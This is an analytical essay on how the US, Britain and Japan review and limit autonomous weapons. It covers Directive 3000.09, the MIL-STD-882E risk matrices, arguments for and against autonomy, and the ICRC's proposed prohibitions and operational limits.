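Autonomous weapons outside certain exempt categories need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering in the first and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second.

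At the first review, the weapon is only a design. Officials check, among other things, that it would let people exercise judgment, that it would stay within the intended time and area, that its way of choosing targets "accounts for risks to non-targets", and that there is a plan for testing. By the second review, there should be test results. Officials check that the tests assessed the weapon's performance under realistic conditions, that engineers can correct unintended behaviour fast enough, that crews are adequately trained, and that someone is monitoring for changes that could cause failures. Lawyers review the weapon both times.

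The early review is useful because adding a communications link or a smaller fuel tank is inexpensive while the weapon is still being designed. After a service has spent several years and billions of dollars on the weapon, refusing to field it is much harder.

Under the directive, an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. This suits a missile that changes every few years better than a drone whose makers retrain its targeting software every fortnight, because twenty small updates can add up to a substantial change. The directive doesn't explain how to decide when a difference has become substantial.

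Four kinds of weapon don't need the senior reviews:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no intended autonomous mode.
- Supervised autonomous weapons that defend occupied bases, vehicles, ships or aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target objects and not people.
- Supervised autonomous weapons that target objects in order to defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles or vessels.
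- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as jamming a radar.

These weapons still have to meet the directive's rules on design, testing and training. Mines and cyberweapons fall outside the directive altogether.

Two of the changes in the 2023 revision of the directive are significant for assessing risk, although the Pentagon presented the revision as modest. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), an article from the Pentagon's own news service, said the core of the directive was unchanged. Breaking Defense also found no major new limits, only clarifications, a flowchart and a working group to advise programmes on whether they need a review.

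In 2012 the exemption for supervised weapons covered the defence of crewed platforms and installations. The 2023 text added the defence of uncrewed vehicles and networked defences in which the weapon is not at the base it protects. Scharre considered supervised defences tolerable partly because their crews were close enough to disable them by hand. A weapon that guards a drone boat in the middle of an ocean is now exempt even though it has no crew nearby to disable it.

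The 2023 text also omits the 2012 requirement that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not start choosing its own targets if it loses contact with its operator. A drone designed to do so would presumably still need senior review, because the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons excludes anything with an intended autonomous mode. But designers now have to work out from a definition what the 2012 text stated plainly.

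In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews. Read literally, the waiver clause covers only the approvals and the checklist that goes with them, so the separate duties to test the weapon and train its crew still apply. But under a waiver, no one has to prove to three senior people that these duties have been carried out. Losing that check could be serious in wartime, when testers are in a hurry and enemy countermeasures change quickly, though a waiver for a weapon that closely resembles a tested one might add little risk.

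### What is known of the reviews

In March 2019, more than six years after the directive took effect, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The services may have proposed nothing that needed a review, used the exemptions, or chosen semi-autonomous designs to avoid the extra work. In the last case, the review requirement would have influenced weapon design even though no review took place.

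Officials have since become less forthcoming. Human Rights Watch (2023), an advocacy group that criticises the directive, reported that when an official was asked in January 2023 whether any weapons had gone through the 2012 process, the official declined to discuss individual weapons. That August, a Pentagon expert on autonomy told DefenseScoop that "we have started that process" under the new version, but said the details were classified. A spokesperson then refused to comment on any particular weapon and gave no reason.

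Secrecy about a weapon's weaknesses is reasonable, because an enemy could exploit them. But the Pentagon could publish how many weapons its reviewers have approved, rejected or sent back without revealing how any of them works. The case for accepting the risk after review depends on the reviewers being willing to reject a weapon, and the public has no evidence of whether they ever have.

### How the Pentagon grades a hazard

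The directive requires designers to follow Military Standard 882E, the Department's general method for system safety, which applies to lorries and radars as well as weapons. The standard dates from May 2012, and the Department amended it in September 2023. Engineers list the ways a system could cause a mishap, which includes any unintentional death, injury or damage. They then grade each hazard by how bad the mishap would be and how likely it is.

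Mishaps fall into four categories of severity. A catastrophic mishap could cause a death, a permanent total disability or at least $10 million in losses. A critical one could cause a permanent partial disability, send at least three people to hospital or cost at least $1 million. A marginal one could make someone miss at least a day of work or do at least $100,000 of damage, and anything smaller is negligible.

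Probability has five levels, plus a sixth called "eliminated" for hazards that a design change has removed entirely. The standard defines the levels in words and gives example figures in an appendix. Together, the two scales produce this matrix:

| Probability over the life of one item | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (at least 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
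| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (under 1 in 1,000,000) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The result determines who may accept the risk. The service's top acquisition official must sign off on a high risk. The program executive officer, who oversees a group of related projects, can accept a serious risk, and the project's manager can accept a medium or low one. For high and serious risks, a representative of the forces that will use the system must formally agree before the risk is accepted.

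Under the matrix, any risk can be accepted, even a high one, if the right official agrees. This makes it possible to find out later who decided, and it makes approval harder to get for greater risks. But the officials who sign are also responsible for delivering the weapon on time and within budget. The process includes a representative for the soldiers who will stand near the weapon, but none for the civilians who live in its search area.

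Before anyone signs, engineers must try to reduce the risk, using measures the standard ranks in order of preference. The first is to remove the hazard by choosing a different design, followed by changes that make a mishap less likely or less severe, then safety devices, warnings, and finally procedures and training. Relying on an operator to watch a screen and press a stop button is therefore near the bottom of the ranking. Limiting a weapon to two missiles instead of six ranks higher, and the limit works even if no one is paying attention.

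### Why software gets a different scale

Engineers can estimate how often a fuel pump breaks by running many pumps until they fail. Software doesn't wear out. A targeting program may be right a million times and then wrong every time it encounters a certain kind of tractor, so its failure rate depends on how many such tractors are in the area. According to the standard, estimating the probability that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best", and engineers may not base the estimate on historical data.

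Instead, engineers ask how much control the software has over something dangerous. The standard has five categories:

1. Autonomous: the software controls hazardous equipment, and nobody and nothing else can detect an error and step in before the mishap.
2. Semi-autonomous: the software has control, but there is time for an independent safety mechanism to step in. This also covers displays that an operator must act on immediately to prevent a mishap.
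3. Redundant and fault-tolerant: the software issues a command that someone or something else has to complete, and there are several independent safeguards.
4. Influential: the software gives an operator safety-related information, but avoiding a mishap doesn't depend on the operator acting on it.
5. No safety impact.

The labels are confusing because software the standard calls "semi-autonomous" is closer to a supervised autonomous weapon than to what the directive calls a semi-autonomous one.

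The category and the severity of the worst mishap together give an index from 1 to 5, which determines how much work the engineers have to do. For index 1 they must analyse the requirements, the architecture, the detailed design and the code, and run in-depth safety tests. For index 2 they can omit the code analysis. If they skip the work for an index 1 function, they have to record the software's contribution to the system's risk as high.

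In a Harpy-like munition, one function decides whether a radio signal comes from an enemy radar and, if so, sends the munition into a dive. A wrong answer could kill someone, so the severity is catastrophic. No one can intervene, so the software is in category 1. That severity and category together give the function index 1.

If the designers add a radio link and an operator who can call off the dive in time, the function moves to category 2, but the index for a catastrophic mishap is still 1. The standard therefore requires as much work on the software of a supervised weapon as on that of a fully autonomous one, which seems wise given how easily an enemy can jam the link.

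If the operator has to approve each dive, the function can move to category 3 and index 2, but only if the safeguards are independent. An operator with a separate camera might count as an independent safeguard, but one who sees only the word "radar" on a screen is relying on the same software that made the mistake. If engineers gave that operator full credit, they would do less work on the software without having an independent check on its errors.

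The method assesses how carefully people built and checked the function. This avoids inventing a failure rate but doesn't provide a real one. For software that learned its task from examples, even the most demanding analysis may reveal little, because the behaviour comes mostly from millions of learned numbers rather than instructions an engineer can read. The remaining evidence has to come from testing, which also has limits.

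### A flaw in the matrix

The matrix also obscures the scale of a failure, which is what worries Scharre most. One death is enough to reach the top severity category, catastrophic, so a munition that kills one person by mistake and a fleet that kills 300 get the same rating.

This can make the more dangerous weapon look safer. In the first section's hypothetical comparison, the semi-autonomous weapon fails once in 1,000 flights and kills two people each time, while the autonomous weapon fails once in 5,000 flights and kills 20. If each weapon flies only once, the semi-autonomous weapon's failures are rated catastrophic and occasional, so its risk is high. The autonomous weapon's failures are rated catastrophic and remote, so its risk is only serious, and a more junior official can accept it. Yet the autonomous weapon kills twice as many people over the same number of flights.

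The example is a little unfair, because one in 1,000 is where the occasional level begins. But the remote level covers everything from one in 1,000 to one in a million, so two weapons in the same cell can differ by a factor of a thousand in how often they fail, and by any amount in how many people they kill. The standard lets a service approve its own categories. A programme for autonomous weapons could add one for mishaps that kill more than ten people, or grade all the weapons in the air as a single system. Either change would bring the matrix closer to Scharre's idea of damage potential, but the standard requires neither.

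### What changed in 2026

Congress has started to ask for more information about how the Pentagon uses its directive. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 2024 defence act requires the secretary to tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and to explain it. The 2025 act adds a yearly report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and the 2026 act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver. None of these laws lets Congress block a weapon directly, but a deputy secretary who knows that a committee will see the waiver has some reason to make sure the need is urgent.

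The presidential memorandum set a deadline of 3 September for updating the directive. As of early December, the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version. The 2023 text is still the latest public version, so the public doesn't know what the revision changes or whether officials have finished it.

The memorandum gives some idea of the direction of policy. The White House blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI, and wants agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to deployment. It also calls for "rigorous" security and testing measures. The senior reviews could count as either unnecessary barriers or rigorous measures. The directive will now come up for review every year, which could help the rules keep up with the technology but could also mean that a weapon in development for five years has to satisfy several versions of them.

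The memorandum also gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI, and it requires plans for new computing facilities to include a test range. The government must make sure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without official knowledge and approval. This prevents a supplier from secretly installing an untested update in a weapon. But a supplier that discovers a dangerous flaw can't shut the system down itself, and has to persuade the government to do it.

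Some senators are uneasy about the rewrite. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what the Pentagon was considering, and told NOTUS he feared the department would put policies in place without thinking about the consequences. Mark Kelly, also an Arizona Democrat, added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep people in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*).

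The bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would write the directive's review process into law, so the Pentagon could no longer drop it by issuing a new directive. It would also set criteria for testing and require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets. Without those records, investigators may be unable to tell after an accident whether a weapon misread its sensors or correctly followed a bad instruction. The planned register of failures and near misses would let reviewers compare what testers predicted with what happened in use, which the directive doesn't do. The bill would also require the Pentagon to report incidents and details of its AI safety testing to Congress.

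The bill gives much of the responsibility for testing to the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Liang notes that this year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. According to CSIS, the Pentagon also asked for roughly $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which started in late 2025 with $225 million. Not all of that money would buy autonomous weapons, and other offices also do testing. Still, testing is a weaker reason to accept the risk if the number of systems rises steeply while the main independent tester shrinks.

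The House committee's less demanding version of the bill directs the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive but lets it decide the details. Writing in the summer, Liang thought it was uncertain whether the Senate provisions would pass Congress. The Senate text also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so its supporters see testing and reporting as a way to field more of these weapons.

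### The Autonomous Warfare Command

*U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth announced the command on 30 September in a speech at a Marine Corps base. The command would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. A 30 November memo that Vincent obtained set targets of 7 January for sending the president the name of the first commander and 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. Congress must authorise a new combatant command, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate the powers he already has if legislation doesn't arrive.

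Under the directive, the services develop weapons and submit them for approval, while combatant commanders may use them only in ways consistent with their testing and approval. The new command is meant to have "service-like authorities", so it could end up in the unusual position of both developing autonomous weapons and setting the terms for their use. Special Operations Command already has a similar double role. People who see a weapon fail in the field could correct it quickly, but the arrangement would also remove one of the points at which a separate organisation might object. The memo's mission statement refers to building cheap uncrewed systems rapidly and in large numbers, and doesn't mention safety or testing.

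### Britain and Japan

Britain's main rulebook for military AI is Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It applies to all military AI, from office software to weapons, at every stage from planning to withdrawal. Each major defence organisation must appoint a senior officer responsible for the proper use of AI. Teams assess the ethical and technical risks of their projects, and more senior people decide on the riskier projects.

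This is broader than the American directive but less specific about weapons, and it has no equivalent of the directive's two reviews by named officials for a defined class of autonomous weapon. The British government has separately said that it opposes weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement suited to the context, but people can disagree about what involvement suits a given context.

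British safety practice also uses a different test for whether a risk is low enough. Those in charge of a military activity generally have to reduce risks to life until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that any further reduction would cost far more than it was worth. Under the American standard, the right official can accept a risk once engineers have done what they can within the programme's constraints. A British official should also be able to explain why each further safety measure wasn't worth its cost. It is much less clear how far this principle protects foreign civilians during combat than how far it protects British troops in training.

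Japan's defence ministry issued guidelines in June 2025 for researching and developing equipment that uses AI. Officials classify each project as higher or lower risk, depending on how much the AI influences the equipment's destructive effect. Higher-risk projects then face a legal and policy review and a technical review. The ministry won't develop lethal weapons that operate fully autonomously, without human involvement, whereas the United States leaves that decision to three officials. The technical review covers largely the same topics as the American directive, including human responsibility, operators' understanding of the system, reliability and safety.

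The Japanese guidelines apply early, when changing a design is still cheap. They cover less of what happens after the armed forces receive the equipment. The American directive is stronger there because it includes a second review, monitoring and rules for retesting modified weapons.

### No duty to compare

The American directive doesn't require anyone to compare an autonomous weapon with a semi-autonomous version of it. Reviewers have to check that the proposed weapon accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, but they measure this against the commander's intentions. They don't have to ask how many of those risks would disappear if an operator approved each attack, though a careful under secretary probably would.

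Military Standard 882E comes somewhat closer, because it requires engineers to look for an alternative design that would remove a hazard before they rely on warnings or training. An engineer could treat human approval as such a design. But the standard requires engineers to reduce hazards within the limits of cost, schedule and performance. If a programme has already listed "operates without a link" as a performance requirement, it has ruled out human approval before the safety analysis begins.

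The British publication and the Japanese guidelines don't appear to require the comparison either. The best basis for requiring one is the British principle of reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable. If adding an approval step would prevent many deaths and barely hinder the mission, an official would have trouble explaining why it wasn't practicable. But someone making that argument would first have to estimate how both versions of the weapon perform on the same mission, and a programme can reach its final signature under any of these four documents without that estimate.

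## The case that autonomy can lower the overall risk

A comparison between two versions of a weapon could come out in favour of the autonomous one. A weapon that waits for approval can cost lives by firing too late or not at all, and the people who approve attacks also make mistakes, sometimes out of fear or anger. Supporters of greater autonomy therefore want to count more than the machine's errors:

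total harm = harm from wrong attacks + harm the weapon could have prevented but didn't

Counting only wrong attacks can make the deadlier mode of an air defence system look safer. Suppose an enemy attacks an air base with missiles 100 times. When an operator has to approve every shot, one missile gets through in every two attacks and each of these kills four people, so missiles kill 200. The operator also wrongly approves a shot that brings down a friendly aircraft and kills its crew of two. In autonomous mode, the same defences let through one missile in every ten attacks, so missiles kill 40 people, but the defences also shoot down three friendly aircraft and kill six. The autonomous mode makes three times as many wrong attacks, but total deaths fall from 202 to 46.

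### More missiles than an operator can approve

The argument is strongest for missile defence. An attacker who knows how many targets the defenders can handle at once will send more than that, timed to arrive together (a saturation attack). If 12 missiles arrive within a minute and an operator needs ten seconds to check each one and approve a shot, the operator can deal with six, or only two if the missiles arrive within 20 seconds. In a supervised autonomous mode, the system fires without waiting for approval, and the operator only has to stop the shots that look wrong. This is the main reason why at least 30 countries, by Scharre's count, had defences with such a mode by the middle of the last decade.

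Attacks have grown since then. According to CSIS, Russia's air campaign against Ukrainian cities in October 2025 involved 222 missiles and about 5,300 Shahed-type drones, which are cheap one-way attack aircraft, or about 170 drones a day. A Shahed flies slowly enough for a person to approve a shot at it, so the difficulty is how many arrive at once.

Scharre stressed that these defences have crews nearby and target objects rather than people. Guarding a particular site also helps to keep their risk fairly low. A crew that guards a base or its own ship can learn what normally flies nearby and warn friendly pilots to keep away, and few harmless things fly like an incoming missile. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003, in which human error played a part, show that these conditions don't remove the risk.

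### The American case at the UN

*Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a US paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, extends the argument to civilians. It lists five ways autonomy could help: weapons that destroy or disarm themselves after a set time, software that spots civilians in hours of surveillance video, better forecasts of what a bomb will damage, automated targeting, and fewer occasions when troops must return fire immediately.

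When mortar rounds land on a base near a village, the troops inside have a strong reason to fire at the suspected launch point immediately. If a C-RAM gun shoots the rounds down, the troops have time to find out who else is near the launch point. The gun could therefore save civilians several miles away, and a risk assessment that covered only what the gun hits would miss this benefit.

As evidence, the diplomats gave examples of existing weapons and projects, but no casualty figures. In one, from the Vietnam War, American aircraft flew hundreds of sorties against the Thanh Hoa bridge over seven years before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. Accuracy clearly matters, because the bombs that missed landed elsewhere, but a person had chosen the bridge as the target. Another example, the AMRAAM, is an air-to-air missile that can find its target by radar after launch, but a pilot chooses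 that target. Both weapons are semi-autonomous in the Pentagon's terms. According to Scharre, an operator authorised each shot even with C-RAM, which the United States called an autonomous weapon.

The example closest to an autonomous weapon is the CBU-105, a cluster bomb whose submunitions search for tanks and other armoured vehicles and attack those they detect. This improves on scattering unguided bomblets, but the crew still decides where to drop the bomb. On the whole, although the examples are good evidence for putting computers in weapons, they are weak evidence for removing the person who approves the attack.

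### Fear, fatigue and revenge

In 2010 the American roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, made a bolder claim. He was convinced that machines could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, though never perfectly. He gave six reasons:

- A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target.
- It could carry better sensors than human eyes and ears.
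- Its designers can leave out fear, anger and other emotions that cloud judgment.
- It needn't share the human tendency, under stress, to fit new information to existing beliefs. This tendency may have contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.
- It could combine information from many sources faster than a person can.
- If it worked alongside soldiers, it could report their crimes, which might deter some of them.

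Much of Arkin's evidence about human troops comes from a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% reported mistreating civilians, by hitting or kicking them or damaging property unnecessarily, and 17% agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat civilians as those with low levels. Combat also wears troops down in a way that it doesn't wear down machines. Arkin cites a Second World War study which found that 98% of surviving troops suffered some psychiatric trauma after 60 days of continuous combat.

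The survey gives good reason to think that soldiers could behave better. It can't show that a machine would, because it didn't test one. It also measured attitudes and misconduct, not how often soldiers shoot the wrong person by mistake. Deliberate misconduct belongs in a count of total harm, even though it isn't an accident.

Some of Arkin's reasons apply equally to a remotely controlled robot, whose operator is in no danger and can wait. He partly answered this by pointing out that crews of remotely piloted drones have committed abuses too, and he thought distance made it easier for them to pretend they weren't killing human beings.

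Arkin had much less evidence about machines. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (c. 2013), he described his laboratory's work, which the US Army partly funded, as "baby-steps" and said his team had tested its prototype in simulation. He expected robots to outperform soldiers eventually, "but not soon and not easily", and mainly in narrow situations. Engineers still had to work out how a robot could tell fighters from civilians and recognise people who had surrendered or were too badly wounded to fight. He therefore supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards. But he thought there might be a moral duty to use robots if they did come to outperform soldiers, and he compared this to Human Rights Watch's call for precision-guided bombs in cities.

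### Finishing an attack without a link

In the war in Ukraine, both sides have a more immediate reason to want autonomy, because pilots can lose the signal to their drones. Many of their attack drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through a live video feed. Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (CSIS, March 2025) describes portable Russian jammers that cover 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment, so that pilots lose their drones during the final approach. Hills and buildings also block the signal, and Ukrainian jammers sometimes cut off Ukrainian drones.

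With "last-mile" guidance, a drone can keep steering toward its target if jamming cuts the link to its pilot. The pilot flies the drone until the target is in view and confirms it. A small onboard computer then locks on to the target while the drone is still outside the jammer's range, and uses the camera to steer the rest of the way.

Bondar reports that autonomous navigation of this kind raises the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, so units often need only one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College's website, gives a smaller rise, from 30–50% to around 80%. His starting figure matches Bondar's figure for highly skilled pilots, which suggests that the guidance helps novices most.

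Higher hit rates could reduce harm to civilians. At a 15% hit rate, a unit misses nearly six times for every hit. At 75%, it misses once for every three hits, or about one-seventeenth as many misses per hit. Some of the avoided misses would have landed near homes, though neither author counts the civilians that guidance might have saved.

The figures call for some caution because Bondar is a former adviser to Kyiv, as Breaking Defense noted, and drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have products to sell. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), from the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, is less encouraging. It describes footage of a Russian Lancet drone that locked on to an armoured vehicle, turned away at the last minute and hit a pile of debris. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such guidance for almost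 two years called it "raw" and said that FPV cameras couldn't recognise targets 500 metres away. Bondar credits one guidance kit, ZIR, with locking on from a kilometre.

Even if the higher figures are right, they describe semi-autonomous weapons, because the pilot has already confirmed the target. They support letting a machine steer, which Scharre accepts. Letting it choose the target as well may take little new equipment. According to CSIS, a ZIR drone can carry a preloaded mission to find and destroy targets within a set zone without communications, which would make it an autonomous weapon. The Institute for the Study of War reports that by May 2025 Russia was launching 30 to 50 drones a day of a type that reportedly selects its own targets and needs no approval to strike.

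Armies can also defeat jamming while keeping a human operator. Fibre-optic drones are controlled through a trailing cable, so there is no radio signal to jam. According to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026), they now make up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. But they can fly only as far as their cables reach, and the nearby controllers that Scharre proposed can't be everywhere.

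Armies are therefore also developing onboard guidance. In August, an analyst from a Ukrainian drone regiment described growing use of drones that can complete a mission after jamming cuts the link (24 Канал, *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок*, 2026). Pilots still fly most of the route by hand, and Valle, in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (2026), doubts that full autonomy would be desirable even from a military point of view.

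### The Pentagon's argument for speed

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, has applied a similar argument to military AI in general. In the AI strategy he signed on 9 January (Department of War, 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senior leaders to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". The strategy doesn't define alignment, but the term usually means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend.

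Hegseth wants the military to be able to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. He lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and a monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements that aren't set by statute. The strategy has no separate rules for autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, so the board might claim the power to waive parts of it. However, the directive itself leaves waivers of the senior reviews to the deputy secretary.

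The strategy contains no estimate of either risk. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Hegseth has also said that he intends to increase acquisition risk to decrease operational risk. This is reasonable if the acquisition risk is wasting money on a drone nobody can use. But skipping a test of what the drone does when it loses its link raises the operational risk for the people near it. Testing also delays deployment, and a six-month trial leaves troops without the weapon for six months. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth describes testing and other obstacles as operational risks.

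Bondar and Mande make a more careful case for speed in their 2026 CSIS paper. They write that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia learns from every engagement. But they want the United States to gain its experience in training and exercises, and to study where the systems fail as it gives them more autonomy.

### Averages and worst cases

A commander can't tell from a lower average error rate how bad the worst error could be. In the air base example, suppose that one of the three aircraft shot down in autonomous mode is an airliner carrying 200 people. That mode then kills 244 people, more than the 202 who die when an operator approves each shot, although it makes no more mistakes than before. Past results may not reveal this danger, since the defences could work well through 100 attacks only because no airliner came near. A fault shared by a whole fleet could do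 even more harm.

Results from missile defence may also be a poor guide to attacks on people. A missile heading for a ship is dangerous whatever its owners intend, but a man with a rifle might be a soldier, a farmer guarding his animals or someone about to surrender. ZIR can recognise infantry and civilian cars, but recognising a car doesn't reveal who is in it. In GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, Bondar calls keeping a person in the loop "more like a safety measure" because object recognition has sometimes gone wrong. AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* also objects that AI adapts less well to new or ambiguous situations.

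Better guidance doesn't correct a bad choice of target. If a pilot mistakes a family's car for a military vehicle, a drone with a 75% hit rate is five times as likely to hit it as a drone with a 15% hit rate. Once the drone loses its link to the pilot, the pilot can't call off the attack.

Supporters of autonomy can reply that people cause rare disasters too. The crew of the Vincennes killed all 290 people on the Iranian airliner, so a fair comparison has to include the worst human failures. Militaries can also limit a machine's worst failure by restricting its ammunition, operating area and operating time, without having someone approve every shot. Arkin wanted autonomous weapons to be introduced carefully and gradually, in narrow situations.

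This reply is convincing for a gun that defends a ship but weaker for a weapon that hunts people over a wide area, where the case depends on evidence that machines choose targets better than soldiers do. Arkin wanted that evidence before anyone deployed such weapons, whereas Hegseth's strategy treats the time spent gathering it as a risk.

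## The case for ruling some autonomous weapons out

Arkin and Hegseth disagree about how long a military should wait for evidence, but both would justify using a weapon by evidence that it performs well. A fourth view holds that no test results could justify using certain weapons. Testers can measure how often a weapon misidentifies the objects they show it, but they can't tell a commander what it will encounter in a particular valley next week. On this view, nobody should use a weapon if the commander can't foresee roughly what it will hit, or limit the harm it could do.

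### What the Red Cross would prohibit

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a neutral organisation that protects victims of war and promotes the laws of war, has called for binding international rules since 2021. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) sets out its current position, which starts from the limits of what the weapon's user knows. A soldier with a rifle chooses whom to shoot and when, whereas an autonomous weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general "target profile", such as the shape or heat of a type of vehicle. Its user therefore knows what kind of thing it will attack, but not which one, when, or exactly where.

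The ICRC concludes that before commanders switch on an autonomous weapon, they must judge whether every strike it could make would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it is active. This is feasible for a gun that fires at missiles over open sea for ten minutes, but a drone that hunts lorries around a town all day could make too many different strikes for anyone to check.

The ICRC would prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon:

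- Unpredictable weapons, whose users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain how they work and what they will do.
- Weapons that target people. A soldier who is wounded or surrenders becomes protected at that moment, and a civilian can lose protection by joining the fighting and regain it by stopping. The ICRC doubts that a fixed target profile can keep up with such changes, and it also has ethical objections.

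It would restrict all other autonomous weapons. They could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as warships and military radars, and only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. It would also limit how long a weapon operates, over how wide an area, and how many attacks it makes. As far as feasible, a person would have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off. Where that isn't feasible, the weapon would need a way to destroy or disable itself.

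Ships could keep their missile defences under these rules. The Harpy searches for and attacks radars, which the ICRC accepts as targets if they are military, but its crew would have to keep the search short and away from civilians. The swarm that killed soldiers near Bakhmut would be illegal even in a field with no civilians, because it attacked people.

### How predictable is predictable enough?

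The ICRC wants users to be able to predict a weapon's effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty". It thinks that weapons that use machine learning, and some swarms, are likely to fail this test. Machine-learning software can be too opaque for its users to explain, and some of it can keep changing after launch. Drones in a swarm can react to each other in ways that nobody designed. The ICRC argues that a commander would at best have a set of probabilities for what such a swarm might do, and it doubts that this amounts to anticipating the effects.

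Probabilities are a less reliable way to predict a drone's errors than to predict where artillery shells will land. Artillery crews rely on them because shells from the same gun never land in quite the same place, but gunners know that the shells will scatter around the point of aim. A drone can misidentify something anywhere in its search area, and how often it does so depends on what is there. Probabilities are more reliable for drones when the software stops learning before launch and the surroundings closely resemble those of the tests.

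The ICRC's wording leaves it unclear how to treat that case. A broad reading would rule out most autonomous drones that recognise targets with a camera, while a narrow one would rule out only those that keep learning in flight or that nobody can explain. Scharre predicted in Defense One (2021) that the debate would turn to what counts as an "unpredictable autonomous weapon".

### Limits on targets, area, time and surroundings

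A commander who can't predict a weapon's behaviour precisely can still restrict what it is able to do. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, worked out how for the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They proposed three kinds of control: over the weapon's settings, over the place where it operates, and through human supervision. The first two don't depend on anyone watching a screen, and they reduce risk in different ways:

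| Limit | Effect on the likelihood of an accident | Effect on its severity |
|---|---|---|
| Targets: only objects that civilians don't use, such as tanks | Fewer harmless things resemble a target | Little |
| Area: a small, defined zone | The weapon passes fewer harmless things, and its crew can survey the ground first | A failure can't spread beyond the zone |
| Duration: minutes instead of hours | The weapon passes fewer harmless things, and less can change after launch | A failure ends sooner |
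| Weapon effects: a small warhead, few shots | None | Each wrong attack does less harm, and there are fewer of them |
| Surroundings: barriers, warnings, exclusion zones | Fewer civilians and vehicles come within reach | Fewer bystanders are near each strike |
| Fail-safe: the weapon stops, returns or destroys itself if it malfunctions or leaves its zone | Little | A failure ends without an operator |

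Suppose a drone watches a road for army lorries for four hours. Each hour 500 civilian lorries pass, and the drone mistakes one in 1,000 of them for a target. Each passing lorry is an exposure, meaning an occasion on which the weapon could mistake a friendly or civilian object for a target. The number of mistakes to expect is:

exposures × chance of a mistake at each = 2,000 × 1/1,000 = 2

Cutting the flight to half an hour leaves 250 exposures and an average of 0.25 mistakes. If soldiers also set up roadblocks that turn back nine civilian lorries in ten, there are 25 exposures and an average of 0.025 mistakes, or one mistake in every 40 flights. Giving the drone a single missile would limit it to at most one wrong attack per flight, though it wouldn't recognise lorries any better.

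These limits help even if the test results are wrong. Suppose the true error rate in battle is one in 50, because the enemy has disguised its lorries as civilian ones and the software has trouble telling them apart. The drone without limits would make 40 mistakes, if it had enough missiles, while the one with a short flight and roadblocks would make an average of half a mistake. Both figures are 20 times higher than before, but the limits still remove almost 99% of the mistakes. Testing can't offer this protection, because its value depends on how closely the battlefield resembles the test.

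A drone limited to half an hour of searching will also find fewer real targets, and a commander may respond by launching eight in succession, which restores the original 2,000 exposures. Eight short flights are still safer than one long one if the crew learns of a mistake in time to cancel the rest or checks the road between launches.

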